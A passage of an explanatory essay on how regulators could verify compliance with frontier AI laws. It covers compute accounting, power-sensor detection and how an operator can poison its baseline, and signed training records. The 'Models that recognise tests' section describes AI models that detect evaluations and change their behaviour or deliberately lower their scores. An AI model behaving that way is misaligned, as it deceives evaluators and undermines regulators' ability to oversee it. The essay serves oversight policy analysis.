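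The discovery changed the purpose of nuclear inspections. A speaker in *Experiences in Iraq, South Africa and DPRK*, an oral history from the American national laboratory PNNL, says that stronger safeguards made no sense after Iraq unless they also gave confidence that a state had no undeclared activities. The IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol for this purpose on 15 May 1997. States that adopt it give the agency more information and wider access, but adoption is voluntary, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

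Even with these powers, the IAEA can take years to rule out hidden nuclear work. At the end of 2020, 131 countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements applied the protocol. The agency had concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 72 of them, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. For the other 59, it could conclude this only about declared material.

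The frontier AI laws work more like the inspections before 1991. An auditor in Illinois checks the developer's compliance with its published framework, and the AI Office evaluates models it knows about. The inspectors in Iraq succeeded with help that no AI regulator has, including reconnaissance photographs, surprise visits and the authority of the Security Council. One of them calls these "dream conditions for verification" in PNNL's *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*. The electricity supply at Tarmiya may be the most useful precedent, because training a large AI model also takes a lot of power, and a company cannot alter power measurements that someone else makes.

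### Accounting for computing power

To show that a developer follows the rules on large-scale AI, a verifier needs to answer four questions, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*:

- Did the declared models and outputs come from the training and use that the developer described?
- Do those models have the properties the rules require?
- Does the declared work account for all the computing power in known data centres?
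- Does anyone have hidden data centres?

The last two questions are about undeclared models. A chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed on average, completes about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. Training a model at the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take about 32,000 of these chips three months. A small company could hardly hide that many, but a company with a million chips would need only about 3% of them for the secret run, and regulators might not detect it from the electricity bill alone.

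Shavit proposes inspecting the chips themselves. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would collect snapshots from randomly chosen chips and ask the developer for the matching transcripts. To confirm a match, the inspector and developer would check that training according to the transcript produces the snapshot.

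If a secret training run used 32,000 of a million chips, a random sample of 100 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one. This assumes that the inspector has a complete list of chips and that nobody has tampered with the snapshots. Shavit therefore also wants governments to track chips from the factory. By 2023, companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments may never locate all of them.

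Measuring a chip's electricity use requires less trust in the chip, because the sensor can sit outside it. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A detector was trained on the current drawn when the chip was idle or answering users' questions, and it flagged anything different. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second samples of hidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared work, it detected all 188 training episodes, with a typical delay of three seconds.

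The detector also had a serious weakness. It needed a recording of permitted work for comparison, and an operator could corrupt that recording by secretly training a model while the verifier made it. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of declared work made the detector miss one type of hidden training, without causing false alarms that might have warned the verifier. The sceptic's problem recurs here because the outside measurement depended on a baseline that the operator could influence. Kimpson also used a small model on one chip and did not test an operator that adjusts its disguise to beat the detector.

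Other methods don't need a baseline from the operator, but they can fail against new disguises. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites software that distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy. Kimpson describes a similar system, by Rahman and Tajdari, that was 98% accurate but caught only 43% of training under one unfamiliar disguise.

A different approach would record everything that enters or leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on all the outgoing cables to calculate a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector would keep the hashes, and the developer would keep the data. The inspector could then choose records at random and ask for the originals to check against the hashes. If the developer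 had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one.

The devices would make it harder to get a secretly trained model out of the building without leaving a record, but they would not directly prevent the training run. The design relies on guards or cameras to stop people from using hidden cables, and it does not address secret data centres. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

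Companies that rent computing power are easier to check, because the cloud provider has its own records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses requiring cloud providers to verify the identity and purpose of large customers, as banks do. This would not help with a developer that owns its data centres.

### Tying a model to its records

The AI Office also needs to know whether the model it tested is the one the company trained and uses. Signed training records could partly help it check this. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that trains a model for an engineer and produces a signed record of the data, the settings and the result. If somebody later changes the model, its hash will no longer match the record. The prototype handles simple tasks with tables and images. Even at full scale, the system would not reveal a different model the company had trained elsewhere.

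Outsiders can also look for a swapped model by comparing answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats this as a statistical test of whether a service's answers could plausibly have come from the model it advertises. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) cites an audit in which about 46% of the services advertising leading brands failed an identity check. That audit covered "shadow" services, which claim to offer access to other companies' models, so it does not suggest that frontier developers swap models as often.

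The comparison is difficult because honest changes to settings, hidden instructions or the software that runs a model can also change its answers. *KBF* (2026) finds that existing methods do not yet combine accuracy, tolerance of such changes and reasonable cost. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) adds that many of the alternatives need access to the model's internal workings or a cooperative provider.

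The AI Office has an advantage over these researchers because it can demand both the weights and access to the machines that run the model. Its experts could calculate a hash of the weights they received and compare it with a hash of the weights on the company's servers. But the company controls those servers, and a determined one might program them to return the expected hash. Security features built into the chips are supposed to prevent this, though Baker and colleagues say they still need much work.

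### Which checks are ready

Baker and colleagues group the possible checks into six largely independent layers. Three use technology: security features in chips, taps on the connections between chips, and outside sensors such as power meters. The other three use people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. In principle, a verifier could use any one layer to answer all four of its questions, so if one layer failed, another could make up for it.

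Governments could start now with the verification layers that rely on people, but how well these work depends on how many accomplices a company has and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that companies could circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Neither the EU AI Act nor the American state laws expressly require developers to install any of the equipment for the technical layers.

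| Check | What it could reveal | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | All three deceptions | Ready to use, but effectiveness uncertain |
| Comparing a model's answers | A swapped model that outsiders can use | Working methods with limited reliability |
| Signed training records | A model that does not match its declared training | Prototype for simple tasks |
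| Power sensors | Undeclared training in a known data centre | Successful experiment on one chip |
| Recording all data-centre traffic | Hidden work whose results leave the building | Design without a working device |
| Snapshots saved by chips | Undeclared training on known chips | Proposal that needs secure chips and software |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Hidden data centres | Proposal that would miss many older chips |

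Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. A test takes a tiny fraction of that computing power, so an inspector who accounted for 99% of a company's chips might still miss a test whose result the company hid. Measuring computing power better would make it harder to hide a model, but would do little to prevent selective reporting.

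### Models that recognise tests

An honest developer can also give a regulator false assurance if its model behaves differently during tests. *Evaluation Faking* (2025) uses the term in its title for cases where a model recognises a test and influences the result, but avoids attributing awareness to the model. The developer may then sincerely believe the model is safe and report a good score, and an official who repeats the test may get the same score.

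*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) compares these models to Volkswagen's cars but points out that a model's deception can arise from training pressure alone, without anyone designing it. The paper therefore recommends that evaluators assume some probability that a model is trying to detect the test. More varied tests and closer monitoring of ordinary use would help, for much the same reason that road tests exposed Volkswagen.

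*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that either a developer or a model can deliberately lower the model's score on a test. A developer that trained a model to do badly on biology tests could therefore blame the model if someone discovered that the low scores were deliberate. To fine the developer, the Commission would need evidence of intent or negligence, such as training records or testimony.

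### Combining the channels

If an auditor, incident reports, whistleblowers and the regulator's own tests each independently catch 20% of breaches, the chance that all four miss a breach is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so together they catch 59%.

If all four checks depend on the same falsified records, they will tend to fail together and catch about 20% of cases. An auditor may read logs that the company has edited, while the incident team and the engineers rely on those logs to decide whether anything went wrong. The regulator may also use them to choose which test to repeat. Another auditor using the same logs would add almost nothing, but a separate source that also caught 20% would raise the total to 36%.

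The regulator should therefore ask where each channel's information comes from. An auditor who gets electricity records directly from the power company adds a new source, but one who gets them from the developer may not. The engineers who rechecked the Gujarat audits were a separate source because they measured the pollution themselves.

The 59% is also an average across many breaches, and a deceptive developer will choose one that is unusually hard to detect. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that a developer trying to avoid detection will exploit whichever of their four questions the verifier answers worst. If a regulator could catch 59% of hidden test results and swapped models but only 5% of undeclared models, a developer that could choose among the three would face a 5% risk of being caught. Spending more on detecting the other two would not raise that risk.

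### Developers outside the laws

Some developers do not need to deceive a regulator because the law does not cover them. A company that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls below the American threshold, even if better methods make the model as capable as a larger one. The threshold also gives companies a reason to understate how much computation they used. A developer that used 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations would have to hide only about a tenth of them, which could be less than the error in an outsider's estimate. The gap in coverage is narrower in the EU, where the threshold is lower and the Commission can add capable models that fall below it.

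A person with a copy of a powerful model may need very little computing power to run it or remove its safeguards. Shavit notes that people can copy a model's weights without detection and use them on consumer chips. Checks on large-scale training could help a regulator identify who created a model, but would not show where the copies went.

If a Chinese company that sells its model in the EU refuses to answer the AI Office's questions, the Commission may struggle to collect a fine from assets outside Europe, but it can restrict the model's sale. That threat works only if the company values its European customers. If the company has published the model's weights, officials can test the model without the company's help, but they cannot recall downloaded copies or inspect records held in Beijing about the decision to release it.

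A developer that never offers its model to anyone may escape regulation altogether. An investment firm could train a frontier model solely for its own trading, or a government could build one for its intelligence services. The firm might meet the revenue threshold in the American state laws, but would probably fall outside the European rules if it kept the model to itself. No state attorney general or European official can inspect a foreign government's laboratory without that government's consent.

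Other governments would need either their own intelligence or an agreement with the government concerned. According to Uuk, Virkkunen has said that the EU is pursuing AI rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The November 2026 open letter to EU leaders asked them to support the international Technology Stability Board for AI that Canada has proposed. To check for undeclared models, such a board would need permission to enter its members' data centres, as the IAEA needs a state's consent before it can use the Additional Protocol there.
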